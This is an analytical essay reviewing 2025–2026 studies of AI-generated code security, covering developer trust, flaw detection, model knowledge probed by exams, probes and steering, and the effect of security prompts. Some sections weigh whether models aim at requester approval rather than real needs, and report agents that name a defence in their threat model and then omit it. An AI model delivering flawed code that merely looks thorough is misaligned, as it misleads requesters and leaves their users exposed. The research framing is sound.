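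Not all the developers in these studies readily trusted AI-written code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), most of the 15 professional developers interviewed rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust such code but fewer than half consistently checked it. A flaw can therefore get through even when the person accepting the code has doubts about it.

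### Whether people see the flaws

After interviewing developers about security, Bappy and colleagues watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers could choose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug, and the instructions did not mention security. In most places the paper says that none of them mentioned it in their first prompt, but one passage says that 12 of the 14 did not. The recent interviews should have put security in their minds.

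Only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the instructions had not pointed out. One, while adding a page where users edit their profiles, saw that the program took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID number. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack he had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The developers who missed problems varied in experience.

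Two out of 14 is about 14%, but even if the 14 were a random sample of developers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The developers also worked on different tasks with different flaws, and nobody asked them to search for vulnerabilities. The result shows that professionals often fail to notice flaws during their work, as the premise requires, but not that they would miss them if they looked.

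A planted flaw gives a clearer test because the researchers know what there is to find. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure advice, such as protecting passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Developers often trusted the advice without checking it properly. Warnings and security guidelines made them less likely to use the insecure code, so some of them had missed the flaws because they did not look for them.

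There is even less evidence about people who cannot program. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* is about office workers, but no office workers took part. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for three scripts each: one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people and one to sort files. They then asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each script. It listed 45 in the nine scripts, reaching the limit every time, so the equal totals for the three platforms are weak evidence that their scripts were equally insecure. Some findings, such as unused code, are hardly vulnerabilities, and the paper reports no attacks that would confirm the others. The researchers also assumed that office workers would use the first script that worked, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

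The table shows which of the three claims each study supports.

| Study | Less secure code with an assistant? | More confidence with an assistant? | Flaws missed when looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Probably, on four of five tasks | Yes | Not tested |
| Sandoval and colleagues | No large effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Asare | No; possible benefits | Not tested | Not tested |
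| Jost and colleagues | No significant effect | No difference in trust between free and paid versions | Not tested |
| Mousavi and colleagues | No significant effect | Many wrongly thought their code secure | Not tested |
| Bappy and colleagues | No comparison group | Moderate trust | 12 of 14 missed flaws, but nobody asked them to look |

### The same flaw and four checkers

These results do not give a single figure for how visible flaws in AI-written code are, because visibility depends on who or what is checking. For the pasted-in query in the clinic's search, the order of checkers from least to most likely to detect the flaw is probably as follows.

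1. **A novice.** The clinic's owner would at most notice the crash on O'Reilly, and she has no reason to connect it with an attack.
2. **A functional test suite.** Only a test with an apostrophe would fail, and its message would describe an error in the search and not a security risk.
3. **A scanner.** Scanners look for exactly this pattern. They do worse with other types of flaw, as *Broken by Default* (2026) found when it measured how many they missed.
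4. **A security engineer.** An engineer who reads the function will almost certainly see the flaw, but one with ten thousand lines to review in an afternoon might miss it and do worse than the scanner.

An AI reviewer is hard to place in this order. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed SQL injection and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and spelling. A reviewer asked directly to look for vulnerabilities, as Claude Code was with the office scripts, may do better.

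Who is more likely to notice a flaw can also depend on the flaw. A scanner would probably miss the version that uses placeholders but searches every doctor's patients. But the owner might notice immediately, because a search for Smith under Dr Khan's account would show her another doctor's patient.

### How to measure visibility

Researchers could measure how visible a flaw is by its detection rate, the share of a defined group of checkers who would find it within a set time. If *n* people from the group each review code that contains the flaw, and *d* of them identify it in time, the estimate is *d/n*. For the clinic's query, the group might be practice managers who cannot program, with ten minutes each.

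Some reviewers should receive the safe version, since a person who calls all code dangerous would otherwise score 100%. Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong, so that a lucky guess or a complaint about something else does not count. Half of them could be told to "decide whether to accept this code" and the other half to "find any security flaws". The first group would show what people notice in ordinary use, and the difference between the groups would show how many flaws they miss because they are not looking. In a study of preference training, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators limited time to judge programs, but for correctness rather than security.

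*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can show when a test suite misses security flaws. Participants have 30 minutes to repair vulnerable programs and can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. Their submissions then undergo hidden security tests that try different attacks. A repair that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has a flaw that the visible tests missed. In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of the 16 repairs made without AI passed the functional tests but were insecure, while none of the 16 made with AI did. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the numbers are too small to show a real difference. They plan to run the full study with 60 freelance developers.

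Vulnerability benchmarks rarely measure visibility, although their designs sometimes determine whether one particular checker can detect the flaws. The original vulnerable code in SusVibes always passes the functional tests, so those tests detect none of its flaws. Veracode counts only the flaws that its own scanner reports, so every flaw in its figures is visible to that scanner. Neither benchmark measures how often a human requester would notice the flaws.

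## Whether models know how to avoid the flaws they write

The argument's third premise is that the model could have written the secure version, meaning that it does write it when someone clearly asks. On the SusVibes tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet usually failed to do so even after Zhao and colleagues had named the weakness. Yet several research groups report that models know about the flaws they write. "Know" can mean several things, and a model could manage some of them without the others. With the clinic's patient search, it might:

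- state the rule that a program should pass user input to a query through placeholders
- recognise the flaw when someone shows it the finished function
- represent the flaw internally while writing it, so that its internal calculations differ from those behind the safe version
- write a search that uses placeholders and still finds the right patients.

The premise is about the last of these. The others are easier to measure, and people often treat them as conclusive.

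### An exam on secure coding

*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAUGE, a framework for comparing what models can say about security with the code they can write. It starts with an exam of 6,382 questions, which a language model wrote from 456 secure-coding rules. The rules come from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, and from the CERT standards for C and C++. The questions cover what a rule says, when it applies, how to follow it and why breaking it is dangerous. One question describes a web service that returns another user's profile without checking permission, and the model has to say whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check.

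The four main systems averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. They did worst on questions about why breaking the C and C++ rules is dangerous. A human check of 100 questions found that about 7% of the reference answers were wrong, so scores in the nineties are close to the practical maximum.

Patir and colleagues then had the same systems write code for BaxBench and for CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks with functional tests and exploit tests. SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of Qwen2.5-14B with extra security training.

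| System | Exam score | CWEval: working | CWEval: working and secure | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6% | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| SafeCoder | 90.3% | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCodeRL | 88.9% | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| The same model as a Codex agent | 92.3% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

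The difference between exam score and secure-pass rate averaged 48 points on CWEval and 73 on BaxBench. Patir and colleagues call it a gap between knowledge and "actuation", but much of it has little to do with security. Qwen2.5-14B produced a working web application on only one BaxBench task in eight, so its secure-pass rate would have been low even if all its working code had been secure. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because a model can get about half marks on two-choice questions by guessing but can't write a secure program that way. The share of working code that is vulnerable is a better guide, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval it was 29%.

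Across ten models, those with higher exam scores tended to have higher secure-pass rates. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71 on CWEval (p = 0.025) and 0.63 on BaxBench (p = 0.056). Most of the CWEval correlation comes from the three models with the lowest exam scores. Among the seven that scored above 90%, the published results give a correlation of only about 0.14. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.1 points apart on the exam, but their secure-pass rates on BaxBench were 34.9% and 3.8%. A model that does badly on the exam will probably write insecure code, but a good score is a poor guide to how secure a model's code will be.

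The extra security training did not raise exam scores, and its effect on code was mixed. PurpCodeRL did worse than the original model on CWEval. SafeCoder did better on BaxBench, although the paper gives its secure-pass rate as 8.4% in one place and 4.8% in another.

The Codex agent's results support the third premise much more strongly than the exam results do. The agent is the same model with access to files, a command line and a place to run its code. It solved 109 of the 119 CWEval tasks securely, compared with 72 without those tools, and nobody gave it the results of the exploit tests. On at least 37 tasks, the model was able to write secure, working code but did not when it answered once without tools.

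### Repairs that broke the program

A security reminder in the prompt also helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, raising its secure-pass rate on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%. With the reminder, it passed the security tests on 20 tasks where it had failed them before, and failed them on six where it had passed. Most of the gains came on tasks where its code had already worked.

Patir and colleagues also had the models criticise and then improve their own code. The secure share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working code rose from 71% to 96%, but the share of tasks with working code fell from 85% to 60%, so the secure-pass rate dropped slightly, to 57.1%. When the researchers instead put the relevant security rules in the prompt, the secure share rose by 12.4 points and the secure-pass rate fell by 1.1 points, averaged over both benchmarks.

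In one of the failed repairs, Qwen2.5-14B had to list the files in a folder by running the system command `ls -1`. It replaced the command with a built-in function, which removed the opening for an attack, but the output no longer passed the functional test. In another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had to encrypt data with CBC, a method whose starting value must be unpredictable. It switched to GCM, a more modern method, and the test could no longer decrypt the data. A security engineer might well recommend GCM for a new system, so in some of these "broken" programs the model departed from the specification rather than lacking the skill to write secure code.

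Other failures look more like a lack of skill. SafeCoder had to write a function that puts user-supplied text into a web response header. An attacker can add their own headers by including a line break in the text. The model followed the rule "validate input" without identifying what made this input dangerous. It checked whether the text could be encoded in UTF-8, the standard way of storing characters, but line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked.

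### Models reviewing their own flaws

The claim that models recognise the flaws they write often rests on an experiment in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts each for code where security matters, such as functions that reserve memory or store passwords. Their detection tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 outputs. It backed 1,055 of its findings with proofs from Z3, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy a formula.

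Many of the flagged functions were in C and reserved memory for a list of `n` whole numbers like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each whole number takes four bytes. If the computer stores the size of the request in 32 bits, the largest value that fits is 4,294,967,295, and anything above that starts again from zero. If an attacker sets `n` to 1,073,741,825, the list needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps round to 4. The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers, overwriting whatever is stored next in memory. The safe version checks that `n` is small enough before multiplying.

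However, most current computers use 64 bits for memory sizes, so the multiplication gives the right answer and the program requests about 4.3 gigabytes. Z3's proof is correct for the formula it received, but that formula assumes 32-bit arithmetic and lets `n` take any value. The proof doesn't show that the finished program would run on a 32-bit system or that an attacker could choose `n`.

Blain and Noiseux turned six of seven selected flaws into real crashes or attacks, including a SQL injection that extracted a test database. Some of their findings are certainly genuine, but seven selected cases can't validate the rest. Other scanners missed 88 of 90 proven flaws from an earlier round of testing. They treat this as a failing of the scanners, but if the 32-bit assumption is wrong for most of this code, the scanners may have been right not to report those flaws.

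In that earlier round, which used 50 prompts and five models, Blain and Noiseux also showed the models 89 proven flaws from the models' own code and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of them, or 79%. Results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the knowledge to avoid these flaws but fail to use it when they write code.

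As with human reviewers, the score means little unless we know how often the models called safe code vulnerable, and the paper does not report this. If the five models had also flagged 75% of safe programs, flagging 79% of unsafe ones would be almost no evidence that they could tell the two apart.

In another test from the same round, the prompt included instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of flagged outputs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation hardly improved. Taken at face value, this counts against the third premise, because the prompt included a clear request for secure code and the models usually did not write it. Alternatively, the models may have been writing for 64-bit machines, where the missing check rarely matters.

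Another reason for caution is that Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes the detection tool, and they argue that such verification should be mandatory for some AI-written code. A further reason is that the models were small or already old. The self-review experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

### Choosing between a safe and an unsafe program

A fairer test of recognition makes the reviewer choose between solutions to the same task, so it can't do well by objecting to everything. Rahman, Akil and colleagues ran such a test in *SPLASH* (October 2026). Twelve models wrote 63,684 programs for 899 tasks with exploit tests, about six per model for each task. The reviewer then had to pick a secure program from a group that contained both secure and insecure ones.

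A frontier model used as the reviewer succeeded in 68% of groups, while random picks would succeed in a little over half. It did better when it was given an insecure program and asked to find the problem, and its first choice was the vulnerable statement 70% of the time. On these tasks, a leading model of late 2026 could find many vulnerabilities in finished code but was far from reliable. Some of the tests check for requirements that the request never mentions, so even a perfect reviewer might lose marks.

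Rahman and colleagues got better choices, 77% on the same groups, by reading a model's probabilities instead of asking for its opinion. An auditor model receives the program with an instruction to review it for security, and again with an instruction to review it for style. In both cases it can rewrite the code or copy it unchanged. The researchers do not let it write anything. They calculate how likely it would be to copy each piece of the program, and the score for each piece is

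*log P(copy | style review) − log P(copy | security review)*.

A high score marks code that the model would keep when reviewing style but change when reviewing security. One program passed a user's text to Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever code it is given. The auditor gave what came next in the program a 51% chance under the style review and less than 1% under the security review. The method needs no extra training, so the auditor must already contain a good deal of information that separates safe code from unsafe code. This does not show whether a model uses such information while writing.

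### A security direction inside the model

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers changes step by step. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to security. They studied six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their method had four steps.

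1. They collected pairs of code snippets that did the same job, one safe and one vulnerable.
2. They put both snippets in a prompt, labelled A and B, and asked the model to choose one. The safe snippet was A about half the time.
3. They added the answer "A" to the prompt and recorded the activations at each layer, then did the same with "B".
4. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the vulnerable choice from those for the safe choice, and they averaged the differences over all pairs.

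For *N* pairs, the result at a given layer is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(safe choice) − *a*(vulnerable choice)],

where *a* stands for the activations. Whatever the two choices have in common, such as the programming language and the task, cancels out in the subtraction. What remains is a direction in the space of activations that the researchers associate with security. Fifty pairs were enough to give a stable result.

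They measured how closely the activations at each word of a program pointed along *v*. In a function that protected passwords with the outdated MD5 method, some activations pointed strongly in the opposite direction. To change the model's behaviour, they added *v* to its activations as it worked, which researchers call steering. One task asked for code that stores a share order in a database. Llama 3.1 used placeholders when steered towards security, but when steered away from it, the model pasted the user's input into the command, as in the unsafe version of the clinic's search.

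The overall effects were smaller than this example suggests. On 91 tasks, steering towards security raised the six models' secure-pass rates by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Scanners judged whether the code was secure. For Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, steering away from security did not lower the rate.

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code", but their results support a weaker claim. The direction comes from a choice between two finished snippets, so it captures recognition of flaws in existing code, which may not work the same way during writing. The activations at a word are also computed after that word has been written, so a strong reading at "MD5" may mean that the model detects the flaw only after making the choice. And a signal that researchers can read may have no effect on what the model does.

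### Readable information and its influence

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (August 2026), Yan and Yao directly tested whether information readable from a model's activations drives its choice between safe and vulnerable code. They used 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether a program is safe. Using activations from the best layer, the probes were right 71% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of flaw.

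The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They took the 256 heads that were easiest for the probes to read, switched them off one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. For all five types of flaw, the size of this change was unrelated to how easy the head was to read, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head was never among the 60 easiest to read. If the information the probes read had driven the model's choice, the heads that were easiest to read should also have had the largest effects.

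This result greatly weakens the inference from "researchers can detect the flaw in the activations" to "the model took the flaw into account". Some heads did influence the choice, however, so the result does not show that models ignore security when they write. Yan and Yao steered the model at the most influential heads, using one direction for safe code and another for correct code. Their most striking result was for unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds an object from outside data and may run an attacker's code in the process. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero, and the share of correct ones rose from 58.8% to 94.1%.

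For the same flaw, a prompt that listed the pitfalls to avoid cut the share of vulnerable programs to 11.8%, but only 15.7% of the programs were correct. Steering adds no new code to the model, so the model already had the ability to write secure, correct code, and the prompt failed to bring it out. The usual test, asking a model for secure code, is therefore an imperfect way to find out what it can write, because a failure like this one would look like a capability limit.

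These figures probably overstate the benefit of steering somewhat. This flaw had only 51 tasks, Yan and Yao report the steering settings that did best on those same tasks, and another language model judged correctness. Steering did not reliably help with path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. Both this paper and the one by Wendlinger and colleagues studied small models. Only the companies that make frontier models can repeat the experiments on them, because the experiments require access to the models' activations.

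### Warnings during the writing

A reasoning model's intermediate working sometimes shows a security concern that its final code fails to address. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the open-weight model Qwen3.6 had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that the characters `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but the check it then wrote looked only for slashes and empty text. If an attacker enters `evil.com#`, everything after the `#` no longer counts as part of the site's name, so the program contacts evil.com. The model reviewed its draft, found the check sufficient and delivered it.

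Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran six open-weight models on 173 tasks. Even when a model's reasoning mentioned security, between 5% and 61% of its working programs were vulnerable, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Their remedy is a scanner that checks the draft while the model is still reasoning. When a rule matches, the system interrupts the model and inserts a warning that names the flaw, quotes the line and suggests a fix. On tasks where two of the models had normally produced vulnerable code, the share of runs with secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The researchers had tuned the rules to code of this kind, and the warning supplies much of the answer, but the result still shows that the models could write the defence for most of these tasks once they knew where it was needed.

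Models are worse at producing such warnings for themselves. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the likely vulnerabilities in a task before writing the code. These hints reduced the targeted flaws by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o, while some smaller models got slightly worse. Relevant, specific hints helped more than vague ones. The weaker models often couldn't tell which of the many rules applied to the task.

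### Flaws that a capability limit can still explain

Lack of skill now explains little of the insecure code that models write for short tasks with a standard defence. The Codex agent wrote secure code for 92% of the CWEval tasks, using a model that failed many of them without tools. On Rahman and colleagues' tasks, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were vulnerable, compared with 24% to 60% for open-weight models. If a current frontier model pasted the surname into the clinic's query, lack of skill would be an unlikely reason.

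The same models do much worse in large projects. On the SusVibes tasks, most of the working patches from both models were vulnerable. A higher rate is to be expected, because human programmers had already failed on those tasks. But unlike short exercises, the tasks also require finding where a danger arises in thousands of lines of existing code. This may be why the warnings in SecReason helped so much, while Zhao and colleagues gained only three points by naming the type of weakness. An agent warned about timing attacks still has to work out that the early return for accounts without a password makes one possible.

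Models may also be unable to avoid a flaw when the general rule is simple but applying it correctly depends on details, as with the line breaks in the response header. The same may be true of memory handling in C, since the models did worst on exam questions about why breaking its rules is dangerous.

A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may still be unable to avoid them in the code it writes. A reviewer succeeds by finding one flaw and can often confirm it by trying an attack, while a programmer has to avoid every flaw in code that does not exist yet and keep the program working.

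Repeated attempts also don't establish whether a model knows how to avoid a flaw. Rahman and colleagues found that 86% of vulnerable working programs came from groups in which every other working attempt at the task was vulnerable too. A model would fail every time if it could not write the secure version, but also if it could and had a fixed habit of writing something else.

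## Whether flaws appear because nobody asked for security

A model that can write secure code may write insecure code only because the request did not mention security. If this explanation is right, the clinic's owner got the search by surname she asked for, and the flaw is not evidence that the model aims at her approval.

Most real requests for code don't mention security. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, in *WildCode Revisited*, examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote code. A classifier sorted the English conversations by the user's first request, putting 8,017 under code generation and 21 under secure coding. A scanner flagged ChatGPT's code in 1,214 of the English conversations, and only six follow-up messages in those were about secure coding.

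### What the explanation predicts

If the flaws appear because the request was silent, naming the requirement should remove most of the flaws that the model is able to avoid. Flaws beyond its ability will remain whatever the request says, so the gain from asking only means something next to the gain that was possible. Let *p* be a model's secure-pass rate after a plain request, *a* its rate when the request asks for security, and *b* the best rate the same model has reached with any help that does not give away the answer. Then

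*R* = (*a* − *p*) / (*b* − *p*)

is the share of the possible gain that asking achieved. The instruction explanation predicts an *R* close to 1. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on the CWEval tasks, where Patir and colleagues measured 60.5% after a plain request, 72.3% with a reminder and 91.6% with an agent's tools, *R* is 11.8/31.1, or about 0.38. This is a rough figure, because the tools also helped the model write code that worked. The true value may be lower, since *b* records only the ability that researchers have managed to draw out so far.

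### One sentence about security

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 SusVibes tasks. Each model worked in its developer's command-line agent. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, The Weather Report kept full control over the design and conclusions.

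Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports that the models wrote working code on 83% to 95% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure on 24% to 36%. A one-line reminder to follow best security practices added 1 to 8 points, depending on the model.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found larger gains from asking for security in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, in which an agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds part of a project. The requests describe only what the software should do. The best of six agents, running Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code on 25.1% of the tasks. Adding one sentence about security raised the scores of three of four models by 15 to 21 percentage points, but most tasks still didn't result in secure code.

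The difference may come from the tasks. SusVibes tasks involve changing an existing project, where earlier programmers have already made many of the choices that affect security. Two thirds of Wu and colleagues' tasks require writing a whole file or more, so a reminder can influence more of the code.

Some models write less secure code when reminded about security. Flood (2026) gave nine models the same requests with six levels of security guidance in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study by the security consultancy IOActive. Automated detectors scored each program as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. The table shows the average scores for each type of model.

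| Guidance in the request | Anthropic (2 models) | OpenAI (2 models) | Open-weight (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 55.5% | 58.1% |
| "Write secure code" | 60.4% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Type of threat | 59.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Security principles | 60.6% | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| Examples of safe and unsafe code | 60.8% | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Request to review and fix its own code | 61.7% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

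Adding "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of the nine models, and only the two Anthropic models improved. In the smaller test by Blain and Noiseux, a security prompt also made one of five models slightly worse.

No target discussed so far explains why a request for secure code would produce less secure code. The scoring may be part of the reason. In Flood's main ranking, which uses requests without guidance, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks above Claude Opus 4.6, and StarCoder2, an open model from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.4. Either models write less secure code on these tasks as they get better at programming, or the detectors partly measure something other than security. For instance, a model told to be secure might add encryption or a login check, which would give the detectors more code to find faults in.

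### Naming the danger

"Follow best practices" is vague, and a model could comply by taking a few precautions that miss the actual danger. Naming the weakness removes that vagueness, but it raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score on SusVibes by only about three points. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept their hints simple, so better ones might have helped more.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried something close to a named weakness on real requests. They took 1,126 requests that had led ChatGPT to write flagged code and gave them to five newer models in four forms:

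- the original request
- the request with an instruction to act as a security researcher
- the request with a warning that the code has a security issue
- the request with a list of the scanner's findings, presumably from the original conversation.

Prompts that included the scanner's findings gave the best results for most models, while telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help. But the study measured the average severity of the flaws, so a program with ten equally serious flaws scores the same as a program with one. The results therefore can't show whether any of the prompts made flaws rarer. The prompts only slightly changed which types of flaw appeared.

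Asking for security also helps less when the rest of the request conflicts with it. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), security prompts cut the vulnerability rate by 37% for Qwen3-4B, which improved least, and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts helped least where an explicit functional requirement conflicted with secure practice, and up to 19% of those cases got worse. For example, a request to show visitors' comments with all their formatting intact can lead to code that allows cross-site scripting. In such cases the insecure code follows from something the requester did say, and a model that takes the request literally has to choose between two instructions.

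### A paragraph of requirements in 200 applications

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is the largest controlled test of a detailed security request. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from a request that described only its functions and once from a request that added a fixed paragraph of mandatory security requirements. Among other things, the paragraph told the agent to use parameterised queries, hash passwords, check all input and let users act only on their own data.

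Scanners then examined all 400 applications. Asking for security reduced the average number of findings from about 20 to between 13 and 14 for both agents, which came from different companies. Serious findings in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. Two thirds of the findings remained, but many of those were minor or informational, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit any of them.

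Most of the reduction came from settings that apply to a whole application, such as security headers and cookie options. Andročec suggests that asking for security works better when the agent is choosing defaults for something new than when it is editing logic in an existing project. That would help explain why Kabanov's reminder had so little effect.

The security requirements also made the applications larger. The average number of outside packages they relied on rose from about three to more than six, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344, although the rate per package did not rise. Requesters who asked for security therefore had more outside code to trust, and people seldom read that code.

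Some of the added packages had no purpose. The simplest specification describes a page that greets visitors by the name they type, and the secure version of that request still demanded hashed passwords. Among 38 comparable pairs of JavaScript applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included a package for logins or sessions when the request had the security paragraph, compared with 17 when it did not. An engineer would have seen that a program without passwords has none to hash. This is good evidence for literal reading, because the agents carried out requirements that served nobody. (It would also fit an approval target, since a long list of security features may impress whoever wrote the list.)

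Andročec did not include a control paragraph of the same length on a topic other than security. Part of the effect could therefore come from the request being longer and more demanding, which also led both agents to spend more time on each application.

### A threat model and a review

A threat model is an account of who might attack a feature, how they could do it and which defences would stop them. Kabanov made the agents write one before they wrote any code. The agents also reviewed the finished code for security.

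| Help given | Working and secure code | Token cost compared with writing code alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24–36% | 1 |
| One-line reminder | 1–8 points higher | not given |
| Threat model first | 43–49% | about 2 times |
| Threat model first, review afterwards | 47–56% | about 2.5 times |

Model developers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. The cost figures in the table come from Checkmarx, but Lagonsin (2026) says in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the extra checks cost four to five times as much as generating the code.

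If the weakest model stayed weakest and the strongest stayed strongest, the two steps together added 20 to 23 points. In that case, the one-line reminder to write secure code achieved about 5% to 40% of the gain these models could reach, well short of what the instruction explanation predicts.

Extra thinking alone does not explain the improvement. When Kabanov set reasoning effort to the maximum in a spot check, security did not improve and the number of working patches halved. The threat model seems to have helped because it made the agent look for the danger in this feature.

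Two features of the study could exaggerate the gain. Checkmarx describes the results for the threat model as cumulative, which may only mean that each step built on the one before. But if a task counted as solved once any step had solved it, some of the gain would come from extra attempts. The models may also have recalled official fixes, as some did in Endor Labs' runs, and writing a threat model might make recall more likely. Checkmarx thinks the models had probably seen the fixes.

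In several of the failures that Kabanov examined, the agent named the exact defence in its threat model and then wrote code without it. The lack of a request for security cannot explain these cases, because the threat model had already made the requirement explicit and specific. A Checkmarx executive told Lagonsin that models "often know better and do it anyway". The cases fit a model that aims at approval, since a thorough plan reassures a requester who reads only the plan. They also fit an agent that loses track of one item among many during a long task, which happens with requirements unrelated to security too.

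### Why the same gain fits two targets

A model that aims to follow instructions and a model that aims to win approval should both write safer code when the request mentions security. Someone who writes "make sure this is secure" may well read the code closely or run a scanner, so a flaw becomes more likely to lose the model approval. None of these experiments mentioned security while making clear that nobody would check the code, so we can't use them to distinguish between the two aims.

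Andročec counted only what scanners reported, so he could not have observed an improvement anywhere else. His finding that the improvement was greatest in things scanners easily detect is therefore not good evidence that models aim for approval.

A small improvement from a security reminder is harder to explain under either account. If a model could have avoided a flaw and was asked to, it should have written the safe version whether it aimed to follow instructions or to win approval. Kabanov's weak result for the reminder therefore doesn't support the approval explanation, although people sometimes use it that way. The result fits better with a habit that a general reminder doesn't change, or with difficulty identifying which parts of the code are dangerous.

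The results count against a strong interest target. A model that served its requester's unstated needs would have looked for likely attacks without being told to, and on roughly a fifth of Kabanov's tasks that search would have prevented a flaw. The best defence of the models is that the requester pays for the extra tokens, and someone who wants a small feature may not want to pay twice as much for it. But it is hard to imagine a requester refusing to pay that for a function that checks passwords.

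### Whether a competent request already includes security

People expect one another to meet some requirements that a request leaves unstated, but the instruction explanation assumes that a request asks for security only if it mentions it. A homeowner who orders a balcony does not specify that it must hold a person's weight, and a builder whose balcony collapsed could not defend himself by pointing to the order. If the clinic's owner had hired an engineer, she would have expected the search to keep strangers out of her records, and most engineers would have agreed that this was part of the job. On this view, a model that pastes the surname into the query has misread the request, because the request's ordinary meaning included some protection.

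Models often supply other things that a request leaves out. *Secure Vibe Coding*, from the research firm Forrester, describes an analyst who asked the Cursor editor for an application that returns the weather for a postcode. Cursor's questions included whether he wanted Fahrenheit, humidity and a blue button. He had mentioned none of these, and all of them would be visible on the screen. A model that fills in visible details but omits invisible ones is not reading the request literally, and it starts to look as if it is aiming for approval. One anecdote can't establish that pattern, and a model that imitates human writing would also show it, because people who write about small applications discuss buttons more often than attackers.

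A good objection to treating security as implied is that some of it depends on decisions only the requester can make. One clinic may want its doctors to see only their own patients, while another may need them to cover for one another. A request for a search by surname doesn't imply either rule. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on this kind of unstated policy. An engineer in the same position would ask, and a model that guesses makes a decision that belongs to the owner. The objection does not apply to SQL injection, which every clinic would want to prevent.

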